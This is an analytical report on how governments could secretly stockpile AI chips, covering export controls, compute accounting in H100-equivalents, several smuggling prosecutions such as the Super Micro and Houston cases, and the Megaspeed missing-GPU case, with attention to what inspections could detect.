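# How states could secretly accumulate AI chips, and what chip accounting could detect

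## AI chips, export controls and the problem of a hidden stock

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design first used for video games that suits AI because it performs many multiplications at once. The best known is the H100, which the American company Nvidia began selling in 2022. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of such chips working together for weeks or months. Governments that want to influence who builds advanced AI have therefore focused on the chips. The United States has restricted their export to China since 2022, and many proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on being able to count them.

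A count of that kind fails if a state holds chips that no outsider knows about. There is a fair amount of evidence on how a government could build up such a stock and how likely anyone would be to notice, but nearly all of it comes from China's efforts to get around American export law. Evading export law differs in important ways from deceiving inspectors under a treaty.

### From designer to data centre

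Nvidia designs its chips and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the leading AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one component. A server maker mounts these components, commonly eight to a server, and adds ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Distributors and resellers buy many of these servers and sell them to data centre operators, who wire thousands of them together and either use the computing power themselves or rent it out. The person who runs a model may be four or five transactions away from Nvidia. China has a shorter supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips and the foundry SMIC makes most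 of them. HBM supply is a main limit on its output.

A handful of firms know almost exactly how many advanced chips were made in a given quarter. Further down the supply chain, after the server makers, many buyers in dozens of countries hold the records, and some of them resell the chips. So it is much easier to establish how many chips exist than where they all are.

The hardware is also bulky, which makes it harder to hide. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts when running, but it draws no power in storage. A state therefore needs only floor space and discretion to keep chips for later, but it needs an industrial-scale power supply to use them.

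### Two units of computing power

A bare count of chips says little, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e): a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, divided by the same figure for one H100. ("8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise and quicker to process.)

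US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. In an example from the rules' technical note, reproduced in Gomsa (2026), 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits comes to 4,800 TPP. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest value counts. Exporters must leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. For most purposes, dividing TPP by that number converts it to H100e.

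Suppose a state has hidden 40,000 H100s and 40,000 B200s, a later Nvidia chip equivalent to about 2.5 H100e. The hidden stock totals about 140,000 H100e, with 40,000 from the H100s and 100,000 from the B200s. These 80,000 chips would fill 10,000 eight-chip servers. At their rated power, they would draw roughly 70 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking.

The hidden stock in the example would be only 0.7 per cent of worldwide sales from 2022 to the end of 2025, which are estimated at about 20 million H100e. According to *AI chips*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth was roughly the same in earlier years, sales in 2026 alone would come to some 30 million H100e, more than in the previous four years together, and the running total would be near 50 million by the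 end of 2026. This extrapolation could easily be off by several million, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's figure for a single product line: Broadcom's shipments of the TPU, the AI chip that Google designs, reached about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

Epoch AI also estimates, from customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. However, a chip that lawfully enters Malaysia and then leaves under a false description still appears in customs records as a Malaysian chip. The Chinese share therefore covers only known chips, and any smuggled chips would add to it unless the estimate already allows for them.

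H100e also has a weakness, because it measures only peak arithmetic. The speed of memory and of the links between chips matters too, especially for running models rather than training them. Using an index that accounts for memory and communication, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6 times. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about 15 per cent of an H100's peak arithmetic but faster memory, so H100e understates how useful a warehouse of H20s is to a state that wants to run models.

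### Four routes to a stock

Smuggling means moving controlled chips into a country in breach of export law, while diversion means passing chips from a permitted buyer to a user or country that was not permitted. The two often happen in one scheme, as when a company in Singapore buys servers openly and then ships them to China with false papers, but diversion can also happen within one country. Since 17 November 2023, US rules have required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May 2026. A data centre in Malaysia that hands its servers to the local subsidiary of a Chinese firm has therefore diverted them, even if the servers stay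 where they are.

Stockpiling means acquiring more chips or chip components than are currently needed and holding them for later. It may be legal, since a state can buy permitted chips, or take a share of its own factories' output, and leave them unused. Export-control authorities have no reason to investigate a lawful purchase, so stockpiling this way could leave no trace in court records.

Remote access differs from the other methods because the chips never enter the country. The user rents computing power over a network from a data centre abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes how Chinese companies have been able to rent capacity this way in Southeast Asia and elsewhere while exports of the same chips to China were restricted. A state would have to hide the customer's identity, since the data centre itself may be publicly known. It would also depend on a foreign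 operator who can cut the connection. Remote access is therefore a poor way to build up a stock of chips, though it may be a rather good way to do secret work.

### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued its first broad restrictions on AI chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that combined high computing power with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower connections.

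On 17 October 2023 BIS announced a revision, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The revision dropped the test of connection speed and relied on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. BIS did so because it had seen Chinese entities use third countries to divert or gain access to restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The same article lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Vietnam among the countries added. In December 2024 BIS also placed controls on HBM through a rule in the Federal Register, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

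After that, the policy both tightened and loosened. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence even for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2023 thresholds. In July the government said it would grant the licences. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100 and more memory, so this was a far larger concession than the H20. BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal for such licences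 with case-by-case review.

These reversals make "the smuggled stock" hard to define. An H20 that reached China in March 2025 was a lawful import, but the same chip would have needed a licence two months later. An inspector under an international agreement would check whether the state had declared the chip, not whether its import had needed a licence.

The most recent change took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule calls these chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence". The requirement also covers transfers within each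 country. BIS decides each application on its merits, weighing how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement (National Law Review, 2026). Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States do not need the licence if the supplier files regular reports. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing under US export law. The same rule limits how much computing power data centres anywhere may rent to Chinese companies without a licence, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

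Accounts of the rule differ on the UAE. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), lists the UAE as a sixth destination with a new licence requirement, subject to an exception for preapproved entities. BIS's summary of the rule names only the other five. An earlier rule probably explains the difference. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from the country groups subject to the 2023 licence requirement into a favoured one. At the same time, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports, it limited access to AI chips to entities it had approved. If so, a buyer in the UAE without approval does need a licence, but it already needed one before November, and the November rule seems to keep that arrangement. In practice, the UAE's exemption depends on whether the buyer is on a list of approved names, while the exemption for Malaysia and Singapore depends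 on where the buyer has its headquarters.

The controls have expanded to countries used for evasion, but with a delay. Chips went through third countries after 2022, and BIS added 43 countries to the controls in 2023. It then took three years to add Malaysia and Singapore. The new licence requirement does not help find chips that passed through either country in those three years.

### Two different secrets

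Smugglers have moved a great many chips into China. It does not follow that China, or any other capable state, could hide a great many chips from treaty inspectors, although that might be true. Both cases involve undeclared chips, but smugglers have to hide their activity from the exporting country's police, while a state cheating on an agreement it has signed has to hide it from inspectors.

One reason is that smugglers only have to keep their secret until the chips cross the border. American agents have no right to enter a Chinese data centre and read serial numbers, so a discovery after delivery may ruin the middlemen while the chips go on working. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, relays a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell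 chips, which the United States bars from export to China. The claim may be wrong, and the companies could have used some of the chips remotely. But even if it is entirely right, publicity does not take the chips away. A covert project under an agreement, by contrast, would have to stay hidden through years of operation, even though its staff would change jobs and it would need a new power supply.

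The standard of proof also differs. A prosecutor must show that a particular person knowingly exported particular goods. Inspectors need much less to become suspicious. If a million chips should exist according to the makers' records, but the declarations add up to 900,000, somebody has to explain the difference, even if nobody can name a culprit. A single undeclared server can also discredit a government's whole declaration, whereas a smuggling network can keep operating after losing one shipment in ten.

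Some of the differences favour the state. Smugglers in the known cases had to deceive American sellers, shippers and customs officers, often from inside countries that cooperate with US law enforcement. A government hiding chips on its own territory controls the customs service and the police, and can put the servers on a military base and make it a crime to talk about them. It can also hold back chips made in its own factories, which no foreign exporter has a record of. So a government might fail at large-scale smuggling and still be quite good at hiding a stock from inspectors.

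Chips that entered a country unrecorded despite export controls would still be there when a later agreement began, and the government could leave them out of its first declaration. The gap in the world's accounts would then appear in the wrong place, and inspectors who traced the missing servers would arrive at an empty data centre in Malaysia or the address of a dissolved company in Singapore. The possible size of this hidden stock depends on how many chips have already been smuggled, and the most detailed evidence on that comes from the prosecution of smugglers who were caught.

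## Smuggling and shell-company purchases in court records

Court papers are detailed because prosecutors can obtain bank transfers, purchase orders and private messages that outside researchers never see. Most of this evidence is one-sided. An indictment is an accusation, and prosecutors choose what goes into it. A guilty plea is an admission, sometimes to a narrower set of facts than the original charge. A judgment comes only after a plea or a trial. In the main AI chip cases, Alan Hao Hsu in Houston and Willy Sun in New York have admitted their part, but most of the other allegations remain untested.

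### Super Micro, from purchase to charge

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant, as it pointed out in a statement the same day, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

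The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Company-1 was a pass-through company that bought in its own name for hidden customers. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, prosecutors date the start of the conspiracy to around October 2023. BIS tightened its controls that same month.

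Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. Prosecutors give a figure for only one short period, between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. The total diverted is therefore between $510 million and $2.5 billion. The buyers may have been hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, although the charges do not give that as a reason.

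Supermicro's own compliance staff became suspicious, and they put holds on shipments and began audits as Company-1's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a reading of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for its purchases. It was sensible for auditors to check this, because servers worth $2.5 billion would draw something like 80 megawatts before cooling, and a company using that much hardware should be able to show where its electricity comes from.

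In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a warehouse that Company-1 rented, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were "dummy" servers, non-working replicas, and that the real machines had already gone to China.

The count of servers allows a rough check on the size of the diversion. In a California case, prosecutors cite an order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. At that price, 2,107 servers would cost about $590 million. Servers with the newer B200 cost more, and at an assumed $450,000 each the total would be about $950 million. If every server in the count was a replica standing in for a real one in China, the diversion exceeded the $510 million floor but may have fallen well short of $2.5 billion. At eight chips per server, the diverted servers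 would hold about 17,000 H100e if all the chips were H100s and 42,000 H100e if all were B200s.

Officials have described the quantities inconsistently. The Justice Department refers to thousands of dummy servers. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the version of the department's announcement issued in Washington, quotes an FBI official as saying that the defendants diverted "hundreds of servers". He may have been giving a cautious minimum, since thousands of dummies would make little sense if only hundreds of servers were missing.

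In December 2025 the US Commerce Department carried out its own inspection, a post-shipment verification to check whether exported goods were where the buyer had said they would be. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for the inspection and put serial-number labels on them. Cameras recorded the work on 18 December. According to EconoTimes, Sun then answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm that represented the buyer.

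The charges followed three months later. The Justice Department's announcement does not explain what first led investigators to Company-1, or whether the inspectors recognised the replicas. The inspection may have exposed the scheme, or agents may already have known about it and used the visit to gather evidence. These possibilities have opposite implications for how well such inspections work.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) dates the plea to 8 October 2026. EconoTimes dates the written plea agreement to 12 November, but news reports had already described the plea in October. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and he is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded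 not guilty. His trial, originally set for November 2026, was postponed to 2027, and EconoTimes gives 3 May as his next court date. Chang remains at large in Taiwan.

Sun's plea makes the account of the deceived inspection much more credible, because he was the one accused of staging it. It is weaker evidence of what Liaw knew or how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Supermicro's independent review concluded in August 2026 that current senior management had not known of the scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

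### Operation Gatekeeper

In Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston investigation, the smugglers worked inside the United States and used a shell company. Hsu owned Hao Global, a Texas firm that had been dormant for ten years. It became active in October 2024 and operated from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025, and prosecutors made the case public that December. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and more than $50 million arrived from China to pay for them.

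The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, reconstructed the deals from the court papers. Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Two Chinese companies paid him through intermediaries in five places. Nothing in the papers indicates that Lenovo took part, and Lenovo says Hsu lied to it about who he was and where the chips would go.

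Hsu made his first purchase in October 2024, when Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that hold up to eight chips each, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. In late November a courier flew the boards through Singapore to Hong Kong.

The second order was for $55.6 million of boards carrying 2,400 chips, and this time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the user. The Wire China identifies the buyer as Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company linked to a data centre logistics firm in Shenzhen. In February 2025 BIS agents detained the first 32 boards in Atlanta. Between then and his arrest in May, Hsu turned to a network of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there, under Fanyue Gong, put a made-up brand name on the chips before export.

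The operation ended after agents "received information" in early May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. They sent in an undercover agent and then removed the chips. The smugglers apparently believed that thieves had taken them, and someone connected with Fortune Global offered the undercover agent $1 million for their return. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data centre company, allegedly organised a team to inspect the goods before payment. Agents watched the inspection on camera, let the ransom payment go through, and detained the goods again when trucks came to collect them.

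Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth of chips had reached China by then, according to Covering Katy News. Hsu paid about $23,000 per chip, so that is around 2,200 chips, or 2,200 H100e.

Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and American policy has complicated their prosecution. On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. In June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to give the defence internal White House material about the policy change. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that the judge had indicated he might dismiss the case if they refused. He withdrew the order within weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026), but he also postponed the trial without setting a new date.

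### Florida, California, Taiwan and Singapore

In a much smaller case in Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 with using a front company to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The company was called Janford Realtor but never took part in a property deal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) lists four consignments. The first two delivered 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which involved ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, so the 400 delivered chips equal about 125 H100e, or 16 ordinary H100 servers.

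The case against Greg Lui is much larger. Lui owned Earthmade Computer, a private company near Los Angeles, and federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024, after telling manufacturers that the users were in Malaysia and Singapore. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) reports that a packing list shows 27 H100 servers going to Kuala Lumpur, and that an alleged co-conspirator later emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone on to China. Earthmade also received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysian shipping companies. At the price of those 27 servers, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s. Some of the chips were A100s, so the total in H100e is probably lower.

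Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers containing the B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The accused include Supermicro employees and a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan. Prosecutors called the manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). EconoTimes reports that 74 of the servers allegedly entered China. At eight chips per server, that would be 592 chips, which is a small number, but BIS had never allowed China to buy the B300.

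Singapore has treated suspected chip smuggling as fraud, because lying to a supplier about the final user is an offence there whether or not the export breaks American law. In February 2025 it charged three men with deceiving server suppliers, in a case involving about $390 million of transactions. K. Shanmugam, then law minister, said in March 2025 that the servers had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips, but he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

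Some attempts failed. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips, and named a buyer in Thailand as the customer. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the order, and that a second order for 500 servers also failed. Authorities arrested the three men in March 2026.

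| Case | Chips or value | Buyer on paper | Transit | Orders or shipments | Charges public | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | $2.5 billion of servers ordered; at least $510 million allegedly diverted | Pass-through company in Southeast Asia | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | 2024–2025 | March 2026 | **Plea:** Sun. **Allegation:** Liaw (not guilty plea), Chang (at large) |
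| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | $160 million exported or attempted; about $50 million delivered | Shell company in Texas | Singapore, Hong Kong; allegedly Canada | October 2024–May 2025 | December 2025 | **Plea:** Hsu, Hao Global. **Allegation:** Gong, Yuan (not guilty pleas; trial postponed in June) |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 A100s allegedly delivered; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Front company posing as an estate agency | Malaysia, Thailand | From October 2024 | November 2025 | **Allegation:** four defendants |
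| Lui and Earthmade, California | Over $300 million of A100 and H100 servers | Supposed users in Malaysia and Singapore | Malaysia, Singapore | 2023–2024 | October 2026 | **Allegation** |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 B300 servers; 74 allegedly delivered | Not public | Not public | 2025 or later | August 2026 | **Allegation:** nine defendants |
| Fraud case, Singapore | About $390 million of servers | Companies in Singapore | Malaysia | 2023–2024 | February 2025 | **Allegation** when charged |
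| Zheng, Kelly and English | 1,250 servers ordered; none delivered | Supposed users in Thailand | Thailand (planned) | From October 2023 | March 2026 | **Allegation** when charged |

The table includes no judgments, but EconoTimes, which counts 14 defendants in five American cases, mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded key evidence. It does not say which cases these belong to, so some of the allegations in the table may have led to convictions, and one may have become harder to prove.

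### What exposed the schemes, and how long it took

Sellers were the first safeguard, with mixed results. One company's checks stopped the $170 million order. Lenovo asked Hsu who would use the chips and accepted his false answer. Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious, but a board member and the head of an overseas office worked against it. The team also had to rely on a visit to a warehouse whose contents the buyer had arranged.

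Government agents had more success when they could physically reach the goods. They seized Hsu's boards in Atlanta and the relabelled chips in New Jersey, and stopped the last two Janford consignments. But the Atlanta seizure only made the network change its route, and agents found the warehouse from a tip. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the informant had reported it "out of the goodness of their heart". He favours paying informants a share of the penalties.

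Once investigators had a suspect, they could draw on a great deal of evidence, because the schemes left traces where American law applies. Company-1's payments passed through banks in New York, and Lui's alleged co-conspirator named the destination in an email. Zheng texted Kelly to delete every reference to China from a sales pitch, and the message is now in the court file. None of the published accounts describes investigators finding a chip in a Chinese data centre and tracing it back to the seller.

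Under an international agreement, a government could withhold much of the correspondence from other countries, but it could not remove the seller's record of the original sale. The fraud in the Super Micro case depended on a mismatch between that record and the servers' real location, which is why the accused allegedly needed thousands of replicas.

The delays were long. Janford's alleged first export came about thirteen months before the charges, and the public learned of Hsu's first export twelve months after it happened. Company-1's first purchases preceded the Super Micro indictment by at least fifteen months. In Lui's case the gap was at least two years and nine months, because his alleged shipments began in 2023. The Keelung case was probably among the quicker ones, since Nvidia only announced the B300 in March 2025. The failed $170 million order led to an arrest only after 29 months,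 although a company had refused it at the time.

The date of a public charge overstates how long investigators were unaware of a scheme. Agents seized Hsu's boards three months after his first export, nine months before the case became public. Gong's operation may have gone unnoticed for longer. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's sworn accusation, dates the alleged offences from November 2023, eighteen months before the New Jersey seizure.

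David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at the firm K&L Gates, told Gerut that most such investigations take years, and that current ones will probably not lead to charges for several more. Court records from December 2026 are therefore a reasonable guide to smuggling in 2023 and 2024, but not to later smuggling. There would probably be few cases about Nvidia's newest chips at this point even if smugglers were moving them in large quantities.

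### Schemes that nobody has charged

The Houston court papers suggest more smuggling than prosecutors have charged. Two of the deliveries to the New Jersey warehouse came from a vendor in Massachusetts, not from Hsu. Gong allegedly gave his instructions in a group chat with 20 to 30 members. Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, asked The Wire China, "how many more like them are there?" He was struck that the ring had operated in the United States, where enforcement is much stronger than in Malaysia or Singapore.

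The smuggling cases in court records may not be representative, and it is unclear which way they are skewed. Careless smugglers are easier to catch, so the known cases may overrepresent people who wrote incriminating messages or shipped from American warehouses. A ring that bought its servers from a reseller in Asia and never used an American bank would leave much less evidence for American prosecutors to find. But a little-known company that buys $2.5 billion worth of servers will worry the seller's compliance staff, so the largest schemes may be the most likely to be discovered.

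The number of cases also depends on how hard governments look for smuggling. Congress has given BIS an extra $44 million to combat illicit exports, according to Gerut, and the administration has asked for enough money to double the enforcement workforce. If prosecutions rise in 2027, the cause could be more investigators rather than more smuggling.

Two cases account for almost all the published value of delivered goods in the American cases. The Super Micro case ($510 million) and the Lui case ($300 million), both still allegations, total $810 million, compared with about $50 million for Gatekeeper. If undetected smuggling is just as uneven, one missed operation like Company-1 would add more to a hidden stock than a dozen like Janford.

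Heim doubts that smuggling rings like the Houston one could supply the 100,000 to one million chips that a cluster for frontier development needs. He thinks their chips may go to research institutions or military users, who can do useful work with far fewer. Nvidia has argued that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", partly because it refuses to service them. The company has an interest in saying so, and Chinese buyers were still prepared to send Hsu more than $50 million for such chips.

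### Did a government direct the purchases?

The strongest evidence of state involvement comes from the Lui case. Prosecutors say his buyers included the Chinese government, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. If that is true, at least one public body in China bought smuggled servers, but it may not have planned the smuggling or known how the servers arrived. A city computing centre or a state laboratory can buy from a reseller like any other customer. Neither Tom's Hardware nor the Los Angeles Times names the agency.

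In the other cases, the known or suspected customers look commercial. Hsu supplied a company in Shenzhen and a logistics firm in Hong Kong. Press reports have named the internet company Alibaba as the recipient of Company-1's servers, which Alibaba denies (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). The Janford indictment discusses China's ambition to lead the world in AI and to modernise its military. This ambition explains why the United States controls exports of the chips, but it is not evidence that an official ordered these ones. In the Houston case, prosecutors declined to speculate whether foreign governments were involved (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025).

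Court records that don't mention a state buyer are little evidence either way, because prosecutors can convict an exporter without proving who wanted the goods or why. Even the smugglers might not know they were supplying a ministry if it bought through two layers of brokers. Profit is also enough to explain the known cases. Kelly drafted a pitch promising millions of dollars per order, and Grunewald believes that many smugglers are ordinary traders who noticed how much money they could make.

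A government could leave a company's smuggled chips out of a declaration as well as its own, so who directed the smuggling may not matter much to the size of a hidden stock. The company's chips would be harder to keep secret, because its engineers and suppliers already know they exist. A government that planned ahead would want chips that few people had handled, but there is no clear example in the prosecutions of a government assembling such a stock.

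## Cloud companies: missing hardware and rented computing

Company-1, the pass-through buyer in the Super Micro case, allegedly needed false leases to explain why it wanted so many servers. A cloud company, which rents out computing power over a network, can explain large orders more easily. It normally buys chips by the thousand, it has working data centres to show visitors, and some of its Chinese customers may be lawful.

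"Diversion from cloud providers" can mean that servers leave the provider's data centre, or never arrive there, and go to a country that isn't allowed to have them. It can also mean remote access, where the servers stay in the data centre and a restricted customer uses them from abroad.

### The gap at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest known case of missing hardware. According to *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov's account of a New York Times investigation, Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, and soon committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips. It rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to customers including Alibaba.

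Megaspeed imported around 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data cited by Thairath Online in its retelling of a Bloomberg investigation. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks that Megaspeed owned at its various sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which quotes both figures, assumes that 80 per cent of the missing chips are B200s and estimates the gap at about 111,000 H100e. By comparison, the dummy servers in the Super Micro case stood in for at most 42,000 H100e.

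The number of missing chips may be larger than the gap between the totals. Crypto News Navigator, another site that retold the Bloomberg investigation, reports that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs. Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000, so over 60,000 Blackwells would be missing. The overall gap is smaller only because Nvidia found more of the older chips than the customs data can account for. The count of Blackwells seen is second-hand, but a surplus of old chips can hide a shortage of new ones, which is a good reason to count chips by model and serial number.

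There are several innocent explanations. One batch of Blackwells reached Megaspeed only in November 2025, perhaps after Nvidia's last visit, although most had arrived more than six months before the Bloomberg report. Nvidia's catalogue covered hardware Megaspeed owned, so it would leave out servers Megaspeed had imported for someone else. Some machines could have been in a warehouse, and Megaspeed might have lawfully sold others to another operator in the region. A server that went to Malaysia and then Indonesia could also appear twice in the customs data.

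If the missing chips were running somewhere in Malaysia or Indonesia, they should be fairly easy to find, because 40,000 B200s and 10,000 H100s would draw about 47 megawatts at their rated power, before cooling. But Tom's Hardware reported in December 2025 that US officials had noticed that Megaspeed's imports didn't match the capacity of its disclosed data centres. Malaysia's trade minister has since said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures would reveal a company that imports far more chips than it can run.

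In September 2024 an American BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in its original boxes, according to an Arabic retelling of the New York Times investigation, *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*. Officials worried that someone would ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but they had no conclusive evidence. New deliveries also come in boxes, so an inspector can't tell from a single visit whether a server is about to be installed or shipped out.

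Nvidia told the New York Times that there was no evidence of its chips being smuggled to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired an American law firm to review its compliance and make a full inventory of its GPUs, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. An independently checked inventory with serial numbers would settle most of the question of whether chips were smuggled.

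### Two years from suspicion to blacklist

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list, as The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* recounts. The November 2025 batch therefore arrived five months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and may have come from a server maker that already had the chips.

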